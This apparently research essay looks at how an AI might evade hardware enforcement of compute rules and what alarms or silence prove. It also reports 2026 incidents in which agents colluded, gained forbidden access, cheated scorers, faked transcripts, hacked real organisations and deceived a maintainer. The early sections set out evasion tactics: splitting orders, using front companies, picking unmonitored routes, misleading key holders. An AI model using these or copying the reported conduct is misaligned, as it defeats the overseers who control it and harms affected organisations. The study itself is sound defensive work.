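The most common innocent explanation for a silent chip is a fault. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. A quiet attack would be hard to distinguish from these failures. A technician working for the AI, perhaps without knowing it, might remove a few chips during routine maintenance and record them as broken or lost. Aarne and Petrie propose making this harder by having a trusted facility destroy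 failed devices and by requiring owners to explain any period when a chip was switched off.

An attacker could exploit a flaw in the device's firmware without opening the enclosure, so the physical sensors wouldn't detect the attack. The evidence would be in the device's logs, which are useful only if they are copied elsewhere before the attacker can change them.

### Older chips and the smuggling trade

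To use chips that lack enforcement hardware, an AI has to get its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's data centre and find a machine to run them on. Extracting the weights may be the easiest step to detect, because it means sending a large amount of data past whatever guards the network. But Aarne and Petrie think extraction might require compromising only one enforcement device.

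After that, an AI's traces would be rental contracts, payments and electricity use, which look much like any other customer's. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of older AI chips, followed by random inspections. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of companies own most of these chips, but they think it would be difficult to prove that no secret government data centre exists. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite images and intelligence work can show the broad scale of a country's investment in computing and power, but little about what the computers are doing. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort.

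Smuggling shows how incomplete the current accounting of AI chips is. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper combines two estimates. One starts with public allegations, many unproven, covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false claims and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each seems to sell.

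The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, a figure it bases partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. In one unresolved case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

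A purchase by an AI would be easy to miss in this market. An order of 1,000 H100s would be 0.15 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate. Investigators who found the purchase would probably blame an ordinary smuggler, so they might recover the chips without learning that an AI had wanted them. Large orders attract more attention. A broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips triggered a compulsory visit from Nvidia, which suggests that an AI would do better to place many small orders through different companies.

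Inspections can also fail. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that prosecutors accused three men of arranging $2.5 billion in orders from the American server maker Super Micro through a company in Southeast Asia. At least $510 million worth of the servers allegedly went to China. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies. Four months later, on the eve of a government inspection, people allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. One of the men has since pleaded guilty and another not guilty.

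A dummy server can pass a visual count, but it couldn't produce a message signed with a real chip's secret key on request. Enforcement hardware would therefore make some tricks like this much harder, though only for chips that have it.

Trade statistics contain traces too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The analysis appeared in September 2026, long after many of the shipments, and a gap of that size doesn't reveal what any single small buyer did.

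In November the United States began to tighten its rules on exporting advanced chips. EconoTimes reports that exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries will need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. That exception could matter because a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold chips on to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026). An AI with a front company could buy or lease chips through such a chain.

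### Making new chips

An AI that wants new chips without enforcement hardware needs a design, a factory, money and a delivery address. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and some of their equipment, posting observers on site, and locking certain machines so that they make only an approved guarantee processor. They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, partly by taking detailed images of the circuits.

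At that rate, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n altered chips is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered chips but only 1 per cent for 10. Like random inspection, sampling would probably miss an AI that needs only a few altered chips.

Random delivery helps more in that case. Suppose the factory distributes its chips at random among 100 equally large customers, one of which is the AI's front company. If 10 chips are altered, the front company has a 90 per cent chance of receiving none of them. To get around this, the AI would also have to interfere with the deliveries, which someone could notice.

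Buying chips below a legal performance threshold breaks no rule. Aarne and Petrie think regulators could probably exempt consumer GPUs, and they doubt anyone will ever train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers. But running a copy of an existing model is much less demanding than training one, so an AI might not need chips that the rules cover.

The version of this route that is hardest to detect might begin in legitimate design work, where an AI helping engineers design a chip could introduce a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake. Tegmark and Omohundro want chip designs that make hidden flaws easier to find, as well as protected records of how each chip was made.

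In an online discussion, a critic suggested that an AI might eventually try to build its own factory in a remote place, and Omohundro conceded that misaligned AIs hiding themselves could be a huge problem. His designs for a safe world require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger to come before that infrastructure exists. He hopes sensors could help, because countries might accept them on their own territory if the sensors provably reported only certain agreed situations. But he said he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

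### Winning over people with access

An AI that acts through a person has to communicate with them, and email records, payments or a suspicious colleague could reveal the contact. But an AI that works with engineers every day already has a reason to write to them, and a dishonest request for a licence may look like an honest one with a tight deadline. If the AI offers a bribe from an anonymous account, the security team may suspect a foreign government or a criminal gang rather than the AI.

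The AI would attract less attention if the key holder never realised anything was wrong. It could describe a forbidden job as routine and ask the key holder to approve it. The signed licence would remain on record, but it would look valid until someone compared the description with the job. If several people have to sign, any of them might make that comparison, unless they all rely on the same AI-written summary.

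A larger conspiracy may not be exposed quickly. Petrie and Aarne expect fear of whistleblowers to limit most corporate cheating to a few trusted employees, but they also cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

### Exploiting a gap in the rules

Exploiting a gap in the specification may leave no suspicious trace, because the device approves the program. Suppose the data centre's list of permitted addresses includes a customer's server that forwards whatever it receives. The agent writes a program that sends data to that server and attaches a valid proof that the program contacts only listed addresses, so the hardware runs it. The agent could first test the idea with harmless data, and the test would also comply with the rule.

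The program and its proof would still be in the log, so someone who reviewed accepted programs could find the problem, but an alarm that reports only refusals would miss it. Reviewers would have to distinguish the agent's program from thousands of others whose authors had ordinary reasons for rewriting them to satisfy the rules. They would have a better chance of finding it if they watched activity outside the data centre, such as where the customer's server sends its traffic.

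### When small risks add up

Most serious bypasses would take several steps. If each step has an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, the chance of completing n steps undetected is 0.9^n, or 59 per cent for 5 steps and 12 per cent for 20.

| Chance of detection per step | 5 steps unseen | 20 steps unseen | 50 steps unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
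| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

Sensors that are individually weak can therefore be strong together, but only visible steps add to the chance of detection. If 17 of the 20 steps are reading, calculation and permitted work, the sensors miss all of the other three 73 per cent of the time.

Detections of different steps may also not be independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the monitoring team understands a particular kind of attack and would recognise every step, and a 90 per cent chance that it would recognise none. Each step still has a 10 per cent chance of detection, but the whole plan has a 90 per cent chance of going unseen, however many steps it has.

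An adversary that can choose how to carry out each step has an even better chance of finishing unseen. Suppose there are two ways to carry out each of the 20 steps, and defenders watch one of them and catch 20 per cent of the attempts made that way. An AI that can't tell the two apart faces an average risk of 10 per cent per step and finishes unseen 12 per cent of the time. If it picks the unwatched way nine times out of ten, the risk drops to 2 per cent per step and it finishes unseen 67 per cent of the time, and if it always knows which way is unwatched, defenders never catch it.

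An AI that can't avoid one step that risks detection can leave it until everything else is ready. Defenders might then have only minutes of warning before the bypass.

Detections can depend on each other in ways that help the defenders. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments. Similarly, engineers who notice the fifteenth step of a plan may be able to trace the first fourteen.

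### Sensors that a system can't map

Defenders can take away the adversary's advantage by randomly choosing, each time, which method of carrying out a step they watch. Knowing where the sensors used to be no longer helps, and in the example the chance of finishing unseen returns to 12 per cent. A secret sensor that stays in one place works only until the AI discovers it, perhaps by noticing which actions people react to.

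Petrie and Aarne describe a random check for data travelling between chips, intended for devices that can't practically authenticate all of it. The sending device attaches something that looks like a signature to every block of data, but only some of the signatures are real, and a secret random number shared by the two devices determines which ones. The receiver checks a random selection of the real signatures. The cryptographic circuits may need to run all the time so that their activity doesn't reveal which blocks have real signatures.

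Part of the purpose is to stop an attacker from rehearsing on a spare device. If a spare device accepts an altered block, it may just not have checked that block. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a device could slow down somewhat unpredictably when it finds an altered block, so that the attacker can't easily tell which change caused the slowdown.

Checking a random sample of blocks works much better against large changes than small ones. If the receiver checks one block in 100, an attacker who alters 500 blocks escapes notice 0.7 per cent of the time, but one who alters a single block escapes notice 99 per cent of the time. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose always checking the most important blocks.

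Random checks are compatible with the openness that Aarne and Petrie want, since designers can publish the method while keeping each random choice secret. But the AI must not be able to read or influence those choices. A data centre that lets its AI agents run the monitoring software may lose that protection.

Visible preparations also raise the hazard rate in the waiting model. In the earlier case with no penalty and k = 0.5, taking four visible steps a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of detection, would raise the rate from 0.05 to about 0.47. Unlike an ordinary replacement, a detection during preparation also warns people. The table assumes that detections are independent, that a detection ends the plan, and that people notice a failed final attempt.

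| Chance of detection per step | Waiting time | Warning yield | Chance of a successful bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 years | 7% | 72% |
| 2% | 3.1 years | 35% | 53% |
| 10% | 1.4 years | 69% | 26% |

Even a 2 per cent risk of detection per step raises the warning yield fivefold. But if getting caught at any stage lowers the system's payoff by 4, the same risk makes every plan worse than compliance. A system that judged the risk correctly would then never begin to prepare, so the sensors would have nothing to detect.

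## What AI systems did when blocked

A system that judged its chances as carefully as in these models would leave most barriers alone. In 2026 several AI systems ran into real barriers, and many of them tried to get past them. The barriers were network controls, other organisations' security and, in one set of tests, only the intended limits of an exercise. None was proof-checking hardware. The best-documented cases all come from training runs and tests, and the testers had usually switched off some safeguards to measure what a model could do.

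### Smaller attempts before the Hugging Face attack

Agents at OpenAI had been getting past controls for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. Nobody had meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent, which also lacked a file, left a note on the service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and by 26 May some had used shared information to get online. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and had gained forbidden internet access.

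On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package service during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered the takeover, took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

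The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

By the strict definition of the warning yield, there was no warning before the network barrier failed. OpenAI mentions no alert about the failed attempt on 8 May, and agents were already getting online when its staff first noticed the behaviour. But there were at least three signs before the much more serious attack on Hugging Face, the earliest about six weeks ahead.

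An AI that bypasses controls for small gains whenever it can may alert people to a larger danger, even if its early attempts succeed. Suppose an agent in the data centre got past the enforcement hardware and ran one forbidden program, just to fetch a missing file. People who noticed could still repair the weakness before another system used it to copy itself to an outside server.

### Why the agents attacked

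METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' motives. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

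About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others, as far as METR could tell, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the trouble began with tasks the agents couldn't solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part.

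Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any of their tasks without doing the task. They held off submitting these answers because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI wasn't using that check, so the answers would have received full marks. The agents instead spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

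METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

These percentages are rough. METR didn't have time to check the classification carefully, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught any. The broader finding, that the agents were trying to get a passing score, is better supported because it fits both the reasoning METR's staff read themselves and OpenAI's separate investigation.

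The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). But METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

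At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small tests. When agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, they always said it was to fool the scorer, not people.

This looks like task pursuit. A hidden long-term plan is less likely, because a system with such a plan would have risked being shut down for a better test score. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model.

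### Agents that worked for one another

In July, many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign of agents leaving the general work to others while they looked after themselves. By contrast, Redwood Research suggested that copies of a fitness-seeker might report one another for a reward. Nobody offered the July agents a reward for reporting, so the case doesn't show that they would have refused one. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training had taught the agents to cooperate, but METR didn't investigate this.

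This cooperation weakens the earlier argument that a good alarm deters an agent from testing a bypass, because that argument depends on the agent having something to lose if caught. Some of the ExploitGym agents had almost used up the computing budget for their task, or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Other agents recruited them for experiments that could end the recruits' runs. An agent that cares about its peers and would lose nothing by being caught has reason to test the bypass however good the alarm is.

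A group like this would probably set off more alarms than a single cautious agent, but it would also learn more from each failure. When one agent tried to force its system to restart and never returned, others warned the board not to repeat the experiment. A failed test can therefore inform both defenders and attackers, and the attackers may react first.

Agents also left their work for later ones. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator rights over the package service. A different AI model could therefore continue where the first had stopped, so in the waiting model, the prospect of replacement gives a system less reason to act early. To raise the hazard rate, developers would have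 to remove what a system leaves behind as well as the system itself.

One agent also held back after weighing the risks. It had prepared an experiment that would interfere with the scorer, but it estimated that this would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, while the risk of spoiling its own task might be above 20 per cent. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. A patient adversary would reason in a similar way, but only the agent's own test result was at stake here, and there is no sign that it was saving the attempt for a better occasion.

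### Tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run took place in April.

Each model had to find secret information hidden in a fictional network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment, the machines were online. The models could therefore leave the test without defeating a barrier, but they used basic techniques to get past the security of the organisations they reached.

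Three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It took the date on the systems, 2026, as evidence of this.
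- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped, but warns against drawing conclusions from three different incidents. It found no model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Anthropic is judging its own products, and its view fits the first two cases less well than the third. A wrong belief about the internet can't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system.

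The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

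Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. But each of those models had only about nine runs, and a model that misbehaved in one run in ten would have a roughly 40 per cent chance of showing nothing in that many. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public offers of help and reusable accounts that later agents found.

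In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

The agent in AISI's test tried to deceive a human reviewer, while METR found that the agents at OpenAI rarely tried to deceive people. These findings are compatible because in both cases the agents tried to deceive whatever seemed to stand between them and a solution. For the ExploitGym agents, this was mostly an automated scorer. An agent that needs a signature to run a forbidden program might likewise try to deceive the key holder, even if it has no plans beyond the task.

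Task difficulty again contributed to rule-breaking. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### How long it took people to notice

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure, published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about a separate intrusion into its own systems led it to compare evidence with Hugging Face.

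The table separates OpenAI's earlier incidents from the attack on Hugging Face, because people noticed them at different times.

| Case in 2026 | Barrier | Who noticed | Time to detection or disclosure | Apparent motive | Did the attempt fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | Limits on internet access and contact between agents | An OpenAI team | About two weeks after the first note between agents | Getting missing files for a task | The first attempt failed, later ones succeeded |
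| OpenAI's package service, from 26 June | Limits on agents' access rights | OpenAI's monitoring and responders | One day to the first alert, nine to discovery of the takeover | Solving or cheating on a test | No |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI's network isolation and Hugging Face's security | Hugging Face | About two days to lock the agents out, five to disclosure, nine for OpenAI to trace it | Mainly learning how the scorer worked | The break-in succeeded, but METR saw no general way of fooling the scorer |
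| OpenAI's internal systems, 9–19 July | Isolation of the test machines | OpenAI's monitoring | Ten days from the first actions, but the same day as the deepest intrusion | Solving or cheating on a test | Partly |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests, from April | The organisations' own security, as the tests were online by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest, disclosed on 30 July | Finding the secret information | No |
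| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | The intended limits of the test, and human review of code | AISI's security team | Three days, then about an hour to stop it | Solving the challenge | The most serious attempts failed |

Detection within two or three days is fast by the standards of this table but slow compared with how quickly the agents acted. On 11 July, an agent could run its own code on a Hugging Face server about 11 hours after data first leaked from it. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. A response two days after an alarm would have come after the decisive steps.

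Detection in these cases also depended heavily on what defenders happened to monitor. AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. It noticed the problem because its general security monitoring picked up traffic through a network that hides where data comes from. The agent had been using this network to get round restrictions on a website, so trying to avoid one control set off another. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, although one of the intrusions had exposed a database of several hundred rows of real data.

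### What carries over to enforcement hardware

The agents would probably also be persistent and willing to cheat when blocked by enforcement hardware, since both traits depended more on the tasks and the training than on the type of barrier. An agent whose program fails the proof check is also blocked, and if it can't find an acceptable program, it may look for another way to finish the task. The cases therefore support the premise that some misaligned system will act too early.

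How often models attempt a bypass could depend heavily on their instructions and software. OpenAI found that models could become more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses in its products. If enforcement devices seldom raised an alarm in ordinary use, good instructions might be the reason.

Attempts to bypass software also take little effort and risk little. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which worked for days, and a failed request usually set them back little. Submitting a faulty proof was similarly easy, although an agent could also check its proofs in private. By contrast, drilling into a chip's enclosure takes a person or robot and may destroy the chip. The 2026 cases are therefore better evidence about bypass routes through software and people than about physical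 attacks or secret chip production.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Agents can take control of an alarm that runs on the same systems as they do. A separate guarantee processor in its own enclosure would keep its keys and records out of reach of an agent that had taken over the main computer, unless the agent also found a flaw in the processor's firmware.

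But the hardware would still enforce only the rules it had. OpenAI's agents left the test environment through a service they had permission to use. An alarm that reported only refusals could have missed this, as with the forwarding server in the data centre example.

OpenAI found that rewards for undetected misbehaviour in training encouraged more of it, a different effect from the one Cotra worries about, in which penalties favour patience. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents were sometimes rewarded after finding a way round a control, and they became more likely to probe their surroundings as the run went on. The model had also trained during the period when agents could exchange messages and get online through the package service.

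If enforcement hardware never let a forbidden program run, this kind of learning would not reinforce attempts to run one. If the hardware occasionally let one through, a model would learn that attempts can succeed. It would then probably make more of them, which would give defenders more to detect but also give the model more practice.

### Cases that nobody has found

The table includes only cases that someone noticed, so we can't tell from it how many systems are waiting. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 20 would attempt a bypass at the first opportunity and 5 are waiting. If people catch 90 per cent of the hasty ones within a year, the record will contain 18 hasty models and no patient ones. It would look the same if 15 models were waiting, or none.

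The record supports firmer conclusions about an individual model. When more than 90 per cent of the established agents on a message board join a conspicuous attack for the sake of a test score, it is hard to believe that most copies of their model are patient. This reasoning doesn't apply to models that have never been caught, or to retrained versions of the same model.

Even some systems that acted hastily are probably missing from the record. Anthropic found three incidents in its files only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, which turned up all three within two days. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Companies may have made several disclosures in one summer partly because they had begun to look for incidents, so the disclosures are a poor guide to how quickly the behaviour is increasing.

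The detection times have a similar bias, because a bypass that takes years to discover can't yet appear in a table of cases from 2026. Suppose half of all bypasses are discovered after a week and the other half after two years. A list made six months after a group of bypasses would include only the first half and show an average delay of one week, although the true average would be about a year.

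More searching would find some of the missing cases, but successful concealment is hard to rule out from records that a system may have changed. METR found only crude fakes in the transcripts. It reasoned that if agents had learned to hide their actions completely, there would probably have been some intermediate attempts, and it saw none. This is fairly good evidence against complete concealment by agents that were developing their methods openly on a shared message board. An agent that worked alone, or tested its methods somewhere else, might not leave intermediate attempts in the transcripts.

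## What an alarm or a silence proves, and whether anyone acts on it

Operators of enforcement hardware will rarely have evidence as detailed as the July 2026 transcripts. More often they'll have a single alarm, or a long period without one. They have to decide how much that evidence should change their view of a system, and then somebody has to act on the decision.

### How far to change one's mind

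Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. For an alarm, it is

P(misaligned | alarm) = P(alarm | misaligned) × P(misaligned) / P(alarm),

where P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true.

Suppose the engineers in the data centre think there is a 20 per cent chance that their model is misaligned. Over a month, their devices detect 80 per cent of misaligned models that attempt a bypass. The devices also raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of aligned models, perhaps because a harmless program came with a faulty proof. A patient model attempts no bypass and, we assume for simplicity, never causes a false alarm.

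For example, if 200 out of 1,000 models in this position are misaligned and 90 per cent of those are patient, only 20 attempt a bypass, and the devices detect 16 of them. The 800 aligned models cause 40 false alarms, so 16 of the 56 alarms come from misaligned models. Among the 944 models that cause no alarm, 184 are misaligned.

If only 10 per cent of the misaligned models are patient, 180 attempt a bypass and the devices detect 144 of them. Misaligned models then make up 144 of the 184 models that set off an alarm and 56 of the 816 that don't.

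| Share of misaligned models that are patient | Chance of misalignment beforehand | After an alarm | After a silent month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 29% | 19.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 78% | 7% |

A silent month is therefore reassuring only to someone who already has good reason to think patience is rare. The silence isn't evidence of that, because if the engineers start out thinking patience is as likely to be common as rare, a silent month should slightly raise their confidence that it is common, to 54 per cent. They need other evidence, such as how the same model behaved when something blocked it, or experiments that change what a model believes about its chances of being detected.

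Waiting longer doesn't help much either. After many months, nearly all the hasty models would have set off an alarm, but the patient ones would remain undetected. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of misalignment never falls below 18.4 per cent in the first case or 2.4 per cent in the second, however long the silence lasts.

An alarm also tends to expose impatient systems rather than the patient ones that critics of the warning argument fear most. In the first case, the chance that a particular model is patient rises from 18 to 19 per cent after a silent month and drops to zero after an alarm. In reality it would stay slightly above zero after an alarm, because a patient system can make mistakes.

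Better devices improve the evidence from alarms much more than the evidence from silence. In the first case, if false alarms fell from 5 to 0.5 per cent, the chance of misalignment after an alarm would be 80 per cent instead of 29, but after a silent month it would still be 18.8 per cent. If the devices detected every attempt but kept the old rate of false alarms, the chance would be 33 per cent after an alarm and 19.1 per cent after a silent month.

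The type of alarm matters for the same reason. Many aligned models will submit a faulty proof, but very few will offer a key holder money, so the offer is much stronger evidence of misalignment.

### Why an alarm is hard to interpret

Working out the false-alarm rate in the example would take a lot of investigation. The table lists four alarms the engineers might see, each with an explanation that doesn't involve a misaligned AI.

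| Alarm | Another explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The device refuses a program | A bug in the software that writes proofs | Whether the program would break the rule even with a corrected proof |
| An agent submits an expired licence | A script that automatically resends old files | Whether the agent's reasoning mentions the expiry date |
| A key holder receives an offer of money | A criminal or a foreign government | The account and machine that sent the message |
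| A sensor reports a damaged enclosure | A careless technician | Who wrote the work order that sent the technician there |

If the engineers establish that an AI acted deliberately, they still have to work out its motive. An event favours one view over another only if it is more likely under the first view than under the second. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to pass a test, which is weak evidence about whether some other system has a long-term plan.

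Yudkowsky and Soares expect clumsy attempts from weak AIs, and so does titotal. Suppose someone thinks strong AIs are equally likely to be patient or hasty, and that the July attack was 90 per cent likely if they will be patient and 95 per cent likely if they will be hasty. The attack should then raise that person's confidence that strong AIs will be hasty only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

An early attempt may also look too amateurish to worry about. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues this in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, using the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police, and people found the threats funny because they knew it couldn't carry them out. Gwern compares this to a small child coldly threatening an adult. Adults can laugh because nearly all children grow up to be moral, but nobody has a similar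 reason to be confident that AI will.

Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happened, so people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated, as they do about the near misses of the Cold War. Investigators of plane crashes and factory explosions often find a series of earlier warnings that people ignored because nothing bad had followed and they had reasons to carry on. Each time a developer patches an AI's odd behaviour, users get a little more used to such behaviour.

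This explains well why a refused program might worry nobody. It fits the July attack less well, because the agents broke into a real company and took its data, which is more than a near miss. People can partly remedy the problem Gwern describes by writing down in advance what they would count as a warning, which makes it harder to redefine afterwards.

titotal thinks the public won't care much about motive. If a robot kills people, its maker may call this a glitch, but to outsiders a malicious machine and an incompetent one look much the same. Anger could then lead to strict rules even if nobody settles what the AI wanted.

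But a strong reaction to the wrong diagnosis may not help. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, so they need to build a better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. Similarly, if engineers wrongly blame a foreign government for an AI's offer to a key holder, they might screen outside email more carefully and leave the AI running.

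### Did people shrug in 2026?

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that humanity had answered the existing warning signs with "a collective shrug". Models had cheated on coding tasks, and in laboratory tests some had tried to blackmail their operators or escape. People could dismiss these cases because they were rare and the scenarios were contrived. The developers also had an incentive to play them down. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that slightly more serious escape attempts wouldn't be news.

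Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a large shock would reliably produce a good response. Before COVID-19, some experts worried about leaks from laboratories doing gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Researchers still disagree about whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest work, yet most of it was still going on in 2025.

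titotal expects a much stronger reaction and has different precedents. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and airline passengers were still taking off their shoes at security two decades later. The Chernobyl accident slowed nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll.

These examples suggest that the number of deaths doesn't determine the response. COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, but the origin of the virus is still disputed, whereas everyone knew what had exploded at Chernobyl. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a shock often helps whoever already has a plan. American officials who had long wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the September 2001 attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with them.

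The two forecasts are also closer than they look. In titotal's fictional future, people dismiss the first escaped AIs as bad malware and the first attempts at manipulation as laughable. Summits and new regulations follow the first deaths, but after a few quiet years people start to trust the developers again. The major powers ban most AI development only after an AI's virus kills several thousand people. titotal accepts that people could become complacent after a feeble attack if there were few misaligned AIs, but doesn't think they would if the attacks kept coming and got stronger.

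People also disagree about how strong a reaction an event must provoke to count as a warning shot. One contributor to the online discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* objects to a definition that requires the event to change the minds of half of current sceptics. COVID-19 would probably fail that test as a warning about pandemics that could end humanity. The contributor expects AI systems to embezzle money and threaten their users, and thinks this would convince most people that the problem is serious.

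OpenAI responded to the July attack by first ending its use of the model behind most of it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

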